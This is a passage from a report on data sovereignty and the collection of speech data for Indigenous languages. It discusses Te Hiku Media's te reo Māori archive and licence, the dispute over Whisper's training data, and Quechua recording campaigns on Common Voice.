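- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

The alliance meant CARE to accompany the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four criteria while the people in it have no say over it.

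First Nations in Canada began developing the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, through work on a health survey. Under these principles, a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information, and can seek control over every stage of research that affects it. It should have access to data about itself wherever they are held, and possession means having physical custody of them. Possession is the most practical principle, because a university that keeps the only copy on its own server will have the advantage in any dispute, however well it consulted people.

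The principles of access and control can conflict. Anyone can download the Puno Quechua corpus, so its speakers have full access to the recordings but no control over them after release.

*Respectful Handling of Data*, a text for the university course BIOSCI 738, reproduces a version of Māori principles under which free, prior and informed consent should underpin all collection and use of Māori data. Where consent is less well defined, stronger governance should make up for it. Consent for speech data is nearly always less well defined, because nobody can list everything that people might do with a recording in ten years' time. Under the governance rule, a project can ask for broad consent if a trusted body will approve or refuse each new use.

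### Te Hiku Media's archive and its ten-day campaign

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of an organisation that kept control of its community's speech and still built a good speech recogniser. It started as a radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. It has a large archive of te reo Māori recordings, including interviews with speakers born in the late nineteenth century, among them the grandmother of its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones.

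In May 2013 the station met elders and other native speakers to decide its direction for the digital era. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that the elders wanted the stories online for community members instead of on cassettes in boxes. Of those members, 84% live outside the Far North, according to Te Hiku's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). The team chose not to host the archive on YouTube or Facebook because uploading there means granting the company rights over the material. Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer, led the building of a separate platform, which opened in 2014.

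Te Hiku turned to speech recognition later, when it wanted to transcribe interviews with speakers in their nineties and found that few people knew the language well enough to do it. Plenty of learners could read te reo aloud, so the team asked people to record prepared sentences. It first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read. This was too slow to produce enough speech, so the team opened the work to everyone through a website and a competition that offered $5,000 to the community group with the most recordings.

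Canoe-racing teams and performing arts groups took part in the recording. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that in ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech with matching text. The average was about seven minutes per person, but one teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, or over six hours at the average recording length. Te Hiku used this data and open-source software from Mozilla to build its first speech recogniser, which it said was 86% accurate.

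The prize works out at about $16 per hour of speech, and only one group could win it, so money can't have been the main reason people took part. Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it. His claim is hard to prove because nobody ran a rival campaign on other terms, but nearly thirty years of local broadcasting must have helped.

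Companies also wanted te reo speech. In August 2018, 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* reported that the American translation company Lionbridge was offering to pay te reo speakers for a project to help develop speech recognition. Jones objected that such companies would sell the language back to the people it came from. Lionbridge replied that technology often ignored minority languages, that its work mattered for the future of te reo, and that it was wholly against cultural appropriation. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

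Taiuru was not convinced by the case against Lionbridge. Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was competing to do the same work, and Taiuru thought both organisations were helping to bring te reo into everyday use. Māori publishers had charged for dictionaries for years without anyone calling it colonisation. But Taiuru was wary of anyone recording voices, and retold a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind and refuses to give it back.

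Neither organisation spoke for fluent speakers who needed the money and might reasonably have taken Lionbridge's offer. Te Hiku had no legal power to stop them. Its authority comes from the people who entrusted recordings to it, and it covers those recordings, not te reo as a whole.

### What the Kaitiakitanga licence permits

Te Hiku holds the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the data, not the owner. Uses must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit must go back to them. The same terms cover the tools Te Hiku makes from the data.

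The licence has several versions. One, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the programming interface through which other software can send audio to Te Hiku's recogniser and get text back. Applicants sign a legally binding agreement that, according to Kukutai, prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, and anything else at odds with Māori data sovereignty. Under the licence, people who send in audio remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

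Another version covers Rongo, a pronunciation app that processes speech on the user's phone. Te Hiku Media receives a recording only if the user chooses to share it, and may then use it to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

The arrangement allows a good deal of sharing. Māori developers have had free access to the tools, and a Māori education company has used them in an app for learners. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the language is related to te reo, started from the te reo data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

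It also depends heavily on Te Hiku's judgement and time. Jones has let data scientists go because they only wanted access to the data. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains that its team is too small to answer every request, so it gives priority to Indigenous communities. As of 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and people doubted whether anyone could enforce it. A contract binds only the people who sign it, so if one of them leaked the recordings, Te Hiku could pursue that person but might have no claim against a stranger who downloaded them. The recordings are better protected by having outsiders send audio to the recogniser without ever receiving a copy of the training data.

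### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, which is 0.2% of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign collected. OpenAI published the models for anyone to use but kept the training data private.

Te Hiku's team responded with *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that a single model able to transcribe many languages was a breakthrough. But in the passage that Willison (2023) singled out, they objected that nobody had explained where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, or who gave anyone the right to make something from it and release the result.

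In Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (Thomson Reuters Foundation, April 2023), Jones thought tools of this kind could help revive a language. But he found it concerning that a non-Māori organisation had released one for te reo, using scraped data with little regard for bias or intellectual property. He thought Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks their language.

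OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment, so the article quoted only a general statement from the company's website about working with industry and policymakers on trustworthy AI. In its release announcement, OpenAI had presented the open models as a foundation for useful applications and further research, which is probably the best defence of what it did. Anyone, including a Māori school, could now transcribe te reo for free, and the company had gathered te reo the same way as every other language.

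That defence doesn't address permission. OpenAI published no list of the recordings, so nobody outside the company can tell who is speaking in those 1,381 hours, whether the speakers or their families object, or even whether all the speech is in te reo.

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* working with Māori on how others could use their data, and then retraining Whisper without te reo Māori. A Hugging Face employee answered that only OpenAI could retrain the model because no one else had the training data. As a workaround, he suggested that developers block Whisper from picking Māori when it chooses a language, which it does before writing any text. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was and how OpenAI had obtained it, and wasn't asking for the data itself.

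### Open release against community control

Most projects choose one of three arrangements. Under CC0, a Creative Commons dedication, contributors permanently give up all copyright claims. A stewardship licence such as Te Hiku's lets a guardian approve some uses and refuse others. A restricted archive is open only to named people, perhaps the speakers' families or community members.

| Arrangement | Who can use the recordings | What the community keeps | What it gives up |
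|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone, for any purpose | The same access as everyone else | Any say over later uses, and the power to charge for them |
| Stewardship licence | People whose purpose the guardian approves | The power to refuse, negotiate and attach conditions | Reuse by strangers, and the staff time that requests take up |
| Restricted archive | Named people or groups | Privacy, and control over sacred or family material | Most outside help, and most chances of improving a recogniser |

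Releasing data openly has often made it available to people who would never have obtained it by asking. Siminchik, one of the largest Quechua speech collections in the research literature, never became openly available, so Huaman and colleagues had to start again in Puno. Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes two decades in which the only datasets to appear were small, private and unavailable to outside researchers. Volunteers then built an open collection of 147 hours with 1,483 contributors.

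Open data also lets other people check the work. Anyone can rerun the Puno tests and look for mistakes, but outsiders must largely trust Te Hiku's accuracy figures, which come from its own test set. Small teams depend on models and software that others have made open. The Puno team used Meta's open model to transcribe 30 hours of speech and trained its own recognisers on a single graphics processor. Te Hiku relied on open-source software from Mozilla and then NVIDIA. Open copies also survive when a project loses its funding or its guardians fall out.

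Te Hiku argues that opening a dataset to everyone doesn't benefit everyone equally. Most Indigenous people lack the computers, money and engineers to make use of one, while a large company has all three, so open access can widen the gap between them. A community that keeps its data can also bargain. Jones and Mahelona expect to work with large technology companies eventually, because people want te reo on their phones, and they would rather negotiate while they still have something to offer.

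Nobody can recall recordings once they have been openly released, so a community that is unsure has a strong reason to start by restricting access, which it can loosen later. But a project that never decides will deprive its language of tools.

Neither side can show that its approach attracts more speakers. Te Hiku collected more than twice as much speech in ten days as the Pashto project did in about three years, even though te reo Māori has far fewer speakers than Pashto. But Te Hiku also had a radio station, a prize and decades of relationships, and Pashto volunteers still contributed recordings under CC0.

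Whisper also shows that stewardship has limits. Te Hiku has kept control of its archive, but it hasn't stopped others from getting te reo recognisers. Te Hiku puts the accuracy of its recogniser at 92%, but Meta's open Omnilingual model also did well on te reo in the *BuzzASR* tests, so a company evidently doesn't need Te Hiku's permission to get a recogniser for the language. A licence is therefore better at protecting particular voices and stories than at controlling who builds technology for a language.

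### CC0 in Puno and Chiquián

The Puno team chose CC0 before it recorded anyone. A team that joins Common Voice has little choice, because Mozilla releases everything collected there under CC0 and requires the sentences people read aloud to be CC0 too. In 2021, Mozilla began exploring a licence closer to Te Hiku's.

In their 2025 paper, Huaman and colleagues, the Puno researchers, call for consent processes that suit the local culture and for work with communities to make sure they understand what CC0 means for their data sovereignty. They also want to explore community licences and agreements to share benefits. Their 2026 release still uses CC0. A community licence could cover future recordings, but those already released would stay under CC0.

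CC0 is easy to defend for most of the Puno sentences, which volunteers read from a screen, but harder to defend for the spontaneous speech. The team's prompts covered health care, farming and technology, and people answering an open question about health may mention an illness or a relative. Only about 5 of the 35 hours in that release had a checked transcript. The team mentions privacy-preserving processing but doesn't describe it, so it's unclear whether anybody had listened to the rest for private details.

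Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025) offers 10.53 hours of another Quechua variety, Chiquián Quechua, from 18 speakers under CC0, but its datasheet forbids users to identify the speakers or to re-host or share the dataset. CC0 gives up the copyright that would normally support a ban on copying, so these bans have to rest on a separate agreement with the person who downloads the files, which someone who gets a copy from a friend has not made.

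The ban on identification is still worth having, because neighbours can easily recognise 18 voices from one variety. But a speaker who hears that sharing is forbidden could reasonably expect more protection than CC0 provides.

### Reaching an agreement before recording

The first task is finding out who has the authority to speak for the community. This was unusually clear for Te Hiku, because five tribes owned the station and it had an established way of consulting elders. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. But Michael Running Wolf of FLAIR, the Indigenous speech project, warned in Context's report that this authority stops at the reservation's borders, so a company can record members who live elsewhere.

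The nearly half a million speakers of Puno Quechua have no single body that can consent for all of them. The Puno team worked with the region's university and a local community group, Illariy Ch'aska, which is a reasonable start, but neither can consent for every village. A team in this position can ask for consent from the assembly of each place where it records. It should then name the people who agreed rather than say that "the Quechua community" approved.

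*Oral to Web* (2026), an account of a project recording small languages in Bangladesh, describes a workable way to obtain consent. The researchers held meetings at every site before collecting data and explained the project's purpose to leaders and participants. They then obtained consent from each speaker and each person who checked the recordings.

The next task is to explain what people are agreeing to. Many Puno speakers don't read Quechua, so the explanation has to be spoken, in their own variety, with time to go home and discuss it. Consent can be spoken and recorded too. People need to hear at least the following:

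1. What the team will record, and which details about the speaker (age, sex, home village) it will publish alongside the voice.
2. That software will learn from the recording, and may go on working after the project ends.
3. Who can obtain a copy. Under CC0 the honest wording is "anyone in the world, including companies, for any purpose, permanently".
4. That somebody could use a clear recording to imitate the speaker's voice.
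5. Who will earn money from the result, if anyone does.
6. Up to what date the speaker can withdraw, and what withdrawal will and won't undo.

Asking people to explain the agreement in their own words is a good way to check that they understand it. It also helps to let them consent to each use separately instead of signing once for everything, since someone may be glad to let a local school use a story but unwilling to let a company have it.

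### Old recordings

Teams building speech recognisers often want to use archives because the recordings already exist, often of the best speakers. But someone who gave a radio interview in 1975 could not have agreed to its use in machine learning, and many of those speakers have died and can't be asked now.

Te Hiku's 2024 agreement with Radio New Zealand (RNZ) shows what careful reuse can look like. RNZ signed a plan with Te Hiku in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the national sound and film archive that holds the old RNZ recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with people and tribes. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) gives the four conditions that came out of this:

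- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- Te Hiku receives only material that has already been broadcast and carries no restrictions.
- Nobody rebroadcasts or reuses the recordings in any way outside the agreement.
- A review checks how well the tools handle dialects, and names that have fallen out of use.

The first batch came from a collection that was already open to the public. This was the first time RNZ had opened its archive for building AI tools, and in return it planned to use Te Hiku's recogniser.

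Even with permission, someone who knows the language has to listen to each recording before it is used for training. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku's language specialists check that recordings are suitable. This slow review lets them remove offensive material and keep restricted knowledge for the people who should have it.

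A community must also know that recordings exist before it can decide anything about them. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) makes findability one of three requirements for research data, alongside governance and community engagement, and notes that few policies protect Indigenous rights over data that universities collect.

Where an institution won't return recordings, a community can sometimes attach its own terms to them. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have added Traditional Knowledge labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels state where the material comes from and how the community wants others to treat it. They have no legal force, so they help mainly with people who are willing to respect the community's wishes.

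Other groups want physical possession of their data. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, are working out how to bring back data about their land and water and host it there. Te Ao Māori News (2026) describes a Māori-led storage service that encrypts data in transit and in storage, so that access stays with the group that submitted it.

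### Payment and sharing the benefits

It helps to keep payment for people's time separate from permission to use their recordings. People who read sentences or check transcripts are working, and a project with a budget should pay them, whatever licence it uses. But if the fee depends on permanently giving up all control, a poor speaker is under pressure to agree. Letting speakers accept or refuse each clause for the same fee reduces that pressure.

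To compensate contributors, Meta paid its Omnilingual speakers, Te Hiku offered a group prize, and the Puno team gave certificates and vouchers. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) criticises the common pattern of communities doing intensive work for researchers without matching recognition, money or influence over the models. Running Wolf told Context that individuals and companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data, and suggested an Indigenous data cooperative that could pay communities and speed up research.

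Sharing later income is harder, because somebody has to be able to charge for the data. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), which its developers tested with a speech dataset in isiXhosa, a South African language, proposes spending licence fees on expanding the dataset. Fine-tuning on the isiXhosa recordings improved recognition by up to 4.6%, which is evidence that the data is useful but doesn't show whether enough customers will pay to sustain the scheme.

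*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) suggests royalties, or a requirement to spend licence fees on language revival. It also favours data trusts, institutions that manage recordings on the speakers' behalf and can keep asking for their consent. To keep results comparable, developers could send their models to be tested where the community keeps its data, instead of collecting everyone's recordings in one place.

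CC0 rules out compulsory fees, since nobody needs permission to use the data. A Puno benefit-sharing agreement would therefore have to be made before release, or rely on the goodwill of companies afterwards. A community can also ask for benefits other than money, such as free use of the recogniser in its schools and radio stations, copies of all the recordings and transcripts, and training for local people who will maintain the system.

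### Why withdrawal fails once a model exists

Many projects promise that speakers can withdraw their consent. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) offers contributors "full revocability rights" while also asking them to consent to model training and open-source distribution. The Bangladesh project leaves the right to withdraw for a later phase. The promise is easy to keep while a recording is on only one server, provided the team knows whose it is. An anonymous collection may lack that information, so the project should give each speaker a code and have a trusted person keep the list of names separately.

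After a dataset is released, the team can delete a speaker's recordings only from the copies it controls. A new version can leave the speaker out, but everyone who downloaded the old version still has those recordings.

Training creates a further difficulty. A model doesn't store recordings in separate compartments, because training keeps adjusting the same settings. In simplified form, after *T* steps the settings are

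θ_T = θ_0 − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

where θ_0 is the set of starting values, η is the size of each step, and g_t is the correction that the program calculates at step *t* from a small batch of recordings. The program calculates each correction from the settings as they stand at that moment. If a woman's voice appears at step 50, it shifts the settings, and every later correction comes out slightly different. Subtracting her own corrections at the end would leave all those indirect effects in place.

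The exact way to remove a speaker's contribution is to retrain the model without her recordings. This is feasible for a small project. The Puno team's best recogniser took 10,000 steps of extra pre-training and 20,000 of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, so the team could retrain it for each new version of the dataset. Only OpenAI could retrain Whisper, and at far greater cost. Researchers are developing approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, but it's difficult to prove that these remove everything the speaker contributed. The workaround that Hugging Face's staff member suggested stops Whisper from choosing Māori as its output language but doesn't remove anything it learned from te reo.

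Retraining a model doesn't change existing copies of it either. The Puno researchers fine-tuned a version of Whisper for Quechua and published the result. The version they started from had already been trained on the te reo recordings, so even if OpenAI retrained Whisper without them, traces of those voices would remain in the Quechua recogniser and in many other models built from Whisper. What a recogniser has learned can also pass to models that other teams train on its transcripts.

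A service like Te Hiku's, where users send in audio and never receive the model, can handle withdrawals much more easily because the operator can replace the only copy. A project that intends to release its model can still give people a fixed period, perhaps several months, to listen to their recordings and withdraw before anything becomes public. After that, it can promise to delete a speaker's recordings from its own storage and leave them out of future versions of the dataset and the model, but it can't promise to retrieve versions that other people already have.

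## Recording the speech

Once people have agreed to take part, a team can ask them to read prepared sentences aloud or to talk freely, which researchers call spontaneous speech. When speakers read aloud, the prepared text serves as the transcript. Spontaneous speech is more like the speech a recogniser will process in use, but somebody has to transcribe it afterwards.

### Reading aloud or talking freely

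Read speech is easy to collect because many people can read the same text. In the Puno Quechua collection, volunteers made 25,382 recordings of 2,070 sentences, about twelve of each. Recordings average five seconds, and a listener who reads Quechua can check one almost as fast as it plays. Repetition doesn't add vocabulary, though. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) puts the total at 34.81 hours, but one recording of each sentence would last under three. The other 32 hours give a recogniser examples of how different people pronounce the same words.

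Recording read speech also requires people who can read the language, and few people in Puno read Quechua. *Huqariq* (Zevallos, Camacho and Melgarejo, 2022) describes a way around this, used for four Peruvian languages. The team took example sentences from official dictionaries and dropped any with more than ten words. Linguists who were native speakers recorded the rest, and volunteers listened to each sentence and repeated it into a phone. People who can't read can contribute this way, and the team still has the text in advance. Volunteers probably copy the linguist's pronunciation, though, so the recordings may vary less than everyday speech.

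Neither reading nor repeating produces the hesitations, repeated words and abandoned sentences of ordinary talk. When Meta commissioned spontaneous speech for Omnilingual ASR, its quality checkers counted a recording as seriously faulty if the speaker sounded as if they were reading.

Spontaneous speech isn't always conversation. In Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026), each person answers a question alone, and the 7,286 Puno recordings average about 17 seconds. Radio speech is closer to conversation but harder to process. For *Siminchik*, Cardenas, Zevallos and colleagues used Quechua programmes whose presenters spoke so fast that software couldn't find the pauses between sentences.

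Most projects probably need both read and spontaneous speech. Recording people reading sentences is an easy way to collect many voices, and it leaves the few people who can transcribe free to work on the spontaneous speech.

### How Common Voice adds a language

Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer recording site, grew from 1,368 hours in 19 languages in its first release to 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages by December 2025, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Huaman and colleagues describe how a language joins:

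1. Someone requests it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and gives its three-letter code from the international standard ISO 639-3. Puno Quechua is qxp, and neighbouring Cusco Quechua is quz.
2. Volunteers translate the site's interface. Reading needs at least 20% of the text. The 2025 paper gives 75% as the minimum for spontaneous speech, yet the Puno team's partial translation, about 26%, was enough to open both.
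3. Volunteers upload sentences under CC0 for people to read, and Mozilla launches the language once it has approved them. For spontaneous speech they upload questions.
4. People record themselves. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each read recording matches its text. Spontaneous answers need a transcript first, which another speaker then checks.
5. Mozilla usually publishes new recordings within three months, with the text, the votes, a code for each speaker, and the speaker's age and gender if given.

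The procedure lets a small group start without building its own software, but volunteers need an internet connection and time. Because of internet costs and limited digital skills in Puno, the team wants to combine online recording with offline campaigns that lend people devices, and to collect recordings through messaging apps.

### The Puno campaign of January and February 2026

Puno Quechua was already on Common Voice when the campaign began. The December 2025 release held 11.63 hours of read speech from 14 people, according to Mozilla Common Voice. *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 2.0* added about 10 hours of spontaneous speech from 26 people.

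Huaman and colleagues divided the work into four phases. In the planning phase, they chose the language code qxp to keep the recordings from being filed under "Quechua" in general, and partnered with the regional university and the community group Illariy Ch'aska. In the preparation phase, they chose the CC0 licence, finished adapting the site and put together sentences and questions to get people started.

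The team had uploaded 2,065 sentences by late 2025, and the March 2026 release has only five more. Nearly all the read speech from the campaign therefore comes from new speakers reading sentences uploaded earlier. One of these sentences, *Taytay wasinta musuqyachin*, means "My father is doing up his house". The list of questions had grown more, from 40 to 150. Some are real questions, such as which foods the speaker doesn't like to eat, but one just asks the speaker to count from one to ten.

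During collection, volunteers could choose to read, speak, listen or write. The team confirmed 292 of the 396 people who registered, but only 151 contributed and 31 finished. A similar project that needs about 150 contributors should therefore expect to register around 400 people.

The published totals, which include the earlier recordings, are 34.81 hours of read speech from 81 people and 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech from 110. Subtracting the December figures leaves about 23 hours of read and 25 hours of spontaneous speech from the campaign, or roughly 19 minutes per contributor. That is more per person than in Te Hiku Media's te reo Māori campaign, which had far more contributors.

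The contributor count of 151 may be slightly too high. Between December and March, the read collection gained 67 speakers and the spontaneous collection gained 84, which add up to exactly 151. This could be a coincidence, but if the team added the two to get its total, anyone who recorded both kinds of speech was counted twice.

Listeners accepted 22,727 of the read recordings and rejected 2,572, about one in ten. They also reported 197 of the 2,070 sentences for review, which suggests the text needed more checking before people recorded it. Most of the spontaneous recordings still had no transcript when Mozilla released both collections on 22 March.

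SIMBig, a data science conference held in Peru, soon made the recordings the benchmark for a 2026 competition to build the best Puno Quechua recogniser, with a proposed prize of $100. According to SIMBig's *Shared Task*, teams could also enter a recogniser for any South American Indigenous language that lacked one, if they supplied their own recordings.

### Siminchik and Huqariq

Siminchik, which means "our language", is the best-known earlier collection. Radio stations in southern Peru donated the audio, as project leader Luis Camacho explained in Global Voices' *Automatic Speech Recognition Project Seeks to Revitalize the Quechua Languages* (2017). The project therefore got hundreds of hours of fluent speech without having to recruit speakers or hand out microphones. The recordings also contained advertisements, music and Spanish. Software removed much of the music and cut the rest into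 pieces of up to 30 seconds, sometimes in the middle of a word.

The team then asked volunteers to transcribe the pieces on a website, with two people working on each one. Volunteers could mark a piece as only Spanish, only music or impossible to understand. Cardenas and colleagues report 432 volunteers and 97 transcribed hours. They give the number of speakers, 11, only for a 10-hour subset that they used to test a recogniser.

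Siminchik isn't openly available, but the organisers of an annual speech translation competition gave entrants 48 to 60 hours of it, according to Ortega, Zevallos and Carraro (2026), in *Giving Voice to the Constitution*. Ortega and colleagues used the whole collection, which Zevallos had helped create, to build a synthetic Quechua voice for reading out Peru's constitution. They combined it with Lurin, a set of read sentences, for a total of about 180 hours. After they removed very short clips and those with music, noise or silence, about 40 hours remained. A collection can therefore have far fewer usable hours than advertised, though much of the other 140 hours may still be good for training a recogniser, which doesn't need recordings as clean as a synthetic voice does.

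Huqariq collected speech from volunteers through a phone app instead of using the radio archive. The app gave each volunteer 200 sentences to repeat and a reward for finishing. Software checked the recordings for noise, silence and length. Native-speaking linguists then voted on them, and two votes were enough to accept or reject a recording. By July 2021, 480 volunteers had recorded 340 hours of Southern Quechua. The linguists had accepted 180 of those hours before the pandemic interrupted their work.

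The same app attracted far fewer volunteers for other languages: 20 for Central Quechua, eight for Aymara and two for Shipibo-Konibo, an Amazonian language with about 22,000 speakers. Zevallos and colleagues attribute the gap to Southern Quechua's larger population and greater involvement in language revival. Huqariq had a private licence in 2022 because private organisations had paid for part of the work. Its makers invited requests for access and promised a CC0 version.

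| Collection | Hours | People recorded | Method | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siminchik | 97 transcribed | Not reported | Radio programmes | No open release; competition entrants received part |
| Huqariq (Southern Quechua) | 340 recorded, 180 accepted | 480 | Listening and repeating | By request in 2022; CC0 version promised |
| Puno, read | 34.81 recorded, about 31 accepted | 81 | Reading from a screen | Anyone |
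| Puno, spontaneous | 35.3 recorded, about 5 with checked transcripts | 110 | Answering questions | Anyone |

The Puno recordings total 66 hours after processing. Huaman and colleagues describe them as the largest collection for any single Quechua variety, which may be true of open collections. But Siminchik's volunteers transcribed about 76 hours of one variety, Chanca (also spelt Chanka), more than twice the hours transcribed in the Puno collection. The Puno collection's clearest advantages are that it is labelled with a specific variety and that anyone can download it.

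### Commissioning speech in 348 languages

Meta paid local organisations to find and record speakers for Omnilingual ASR, aiming for an hour from each of ten people per language in 350 to 400 languages. Keren and colleagues report 3,350 training hours in 348 languages, an average of just under ten hours per language. Some languages reached ten hours with fewer than ten speakers because the people available recorded for longer. Others fell short because nobody could find enough speakers in time.

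The team wrote more than 1,500 questions in English and six other widely spoken languages. One asked whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Recording staff could read the questions aloud, so speakers didn't have to be literate, and speakers answered in their own language. There were far more questions than anyone needed, so speakers could skip those they found dull or uncomfortable. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe how the local birds nest.

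Speakers were not to mention personal details about themselves or anyone else, including full names, addresses, health and political affiliation. Puno's organisers, by contrast, made health one of their topics, which would help a speech recogniser used in a clinic. Asking speakers to describe an invented patient is a safer way to collect medical words than asking about their own health.

While recording was under way, Meta used software to check for damaged files, unexpected lengths and heavy noise, and linguists listened to a few files in each language. The team reported any problems to the recording organisations, which could correct the cause. After the final delivery, trained checkers compared recordings with their transcripts, doing so in depth for 279 languages. The organisations redid faulty work where they could, and Meta excluded the rest.

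Long silences were the most common serious fault in the audio, affecting 27.25% of files. The checkers counted a silence as serious if it lasted more than two seconds at either end of a recording or more than five seconds in the middle. Next came speech cut off at the start or end (15.62%), other voices (10.62%) and background noise (9.42%). Of the transcripts, 51.18% did not match the audio and 21.97% were incomplete or summarised.

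The paper labels all these figures as percentages of files. But the transcript figures add up to about 95%, and the team describes mismatched pairs as rare after its checks, so the percentages look more like shares of the faulty files than of the whole collection. Either way, the most common transcript fault is easy to fix early, since it usually came from someone pairing the wrong files.

### Wrong labels and merged varieties

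A clear, well-transcribed recording can still be labelled as the wrong language. To test for this, Keren and colleagues had speakers from one organisation check a sample of what another had collected, usually a few recordings and up to ten transcripts. Of the 206 languages checked this way, 20 had wrong labels. They warn against applying this result to whole datasets because the samples were tiny, but about one in ten is a high rate for paid work with professional checks.

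Most wrong language codes have ordinary causes. A language can have several names in English and others among its speakers, so people who can't find it in the standard list invent a code. Others pick the code for a sign language with a similar name, such as Hausa Sign Language instead of Hausa. Arabic and Fula, which both have many varieties, caused particular trouble.

Quechua has the same problem. Mozilla Common Voice's datasheet for Yauyos Quechua, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, opens by describing the recordings as "Puno Quechua". The name was probably left over from a copied template, since the language code and the list of districts are right for Yauyos. But someone searching for Puno data by name could easily add 14 hours of a language from another branch of the family.

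Merging varieties on purpose is more defensible. Cardenas and colleagues consider the southern varieties mutually intelligible, and pooling them gives a recogniser more training data. But Siminchik has 76 hours of Chanca and only 21 of Collao, the group that includes Cusco and Puno. Unlike Chanca, Collao distinguishes *tanta* from *t'anta*. The team also converted its transcripts to a Chanca standard, which could remove the distinction from the text even where speakers made it.

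A recogniser trained on this mixture may score well on average but repeatedly confuse such pairs when people from Puno speak. The errors would cluster in certain consonants and certain districts, so a team can find them only if it knows where each speaker comes from. Recording the speaker's home district with every clip takes almost no effort. It lets the team merge the varieties later or separate them without having someone listen to everything again.

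### Too few voices, and whose they are

A recogniser trained on a handful of people learns their voices along with the language. It then does well on those people and worse on other speakers, and its developers won't notice if they test it on the same voices. Even a widely spoken variety such as Chanka can have a very small collection. Its datasheet in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 1.7 hours of speech from eight people, with about three minutes accepted.

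Puno's 81 readers are a big improvement on 14, but they are far from a cross-section of the region. The datasheet lists 57 as female and only one as male, and he recorded 384 clips, or about half an hour. Some of the readers who gave no gender may also be men, but together that group recorded only 28% of the clips. Collections more often have too few women, so a team can't assume it knows in advance which group will be underrepresented.

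Age is also uneven, with people in their twenties and thirties recording 80% of the clips. Three people in their sixties recorded about 15 minutes in total, and nobody gave an age of 70 or over. Collecting the recordings through a university and a website probably explains much of this, because older people are less likely to have read Quechua at school or to be comfortable online. They are also more likely to speak little Spanish, so the people who would gain most from a Quechua voice service are nearly absent from the read recordings.

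The fault shows up as higher error rates for older speakers and men, if the test includes enough of them to measure. More hours from the same volunteers won't correct it. A team could send someone with a recorder to markets, churches and older people's homes. For people who don't read, it could use spoken questions or Huqariq's repeat-after-me method.

### Spanish, noise and narrow topics

Quechua speakers who also know Spanish often mix the two. In one answer from the Puno project about mobile phones, the speaker uses the Spanish words *porque* (because) and *celular* (mobile phone) in an otherwise Quechua sentence. netidee's *Case Study* (2026), the project's own account for its Austrian funder, says that the team chose farming and daily life as topics partly to reduce this mixing. The Siminchik team removed clips that were entirely in Spanish.

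Removing clips that are entirely in Spanish makes sense, because they add nothing to a Quechua recogniser. Discouraging people from mixing the two languages is riskier. It provides purer Quechua for training, which may suit a language revival project. But callers to a clinic will use Spanish words for medicines, dates and documents, and a recogniser trained on few such words may transcribe them as similar-sounding Quechua. A collection for a voice service should include mixed speech and mark the Spanish words, so that developers can leave them out.

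Projects also have to choose how much background noise to accept. The Puno team asked for quiet surroundings and clear pronunciation in its read recordings, and Meta's checkers counted a crowing rooster as a serious fault. Clean audio is easier to transcribe and better for building synthetic voices. But a recogniser trained only on recordings from quiet rooms may fail in a kitchen or a minibus. A sensible rule is to reject a noisy recording only if a fluent speaker can't make out the words, and to keep the rest, labelled as noisy.

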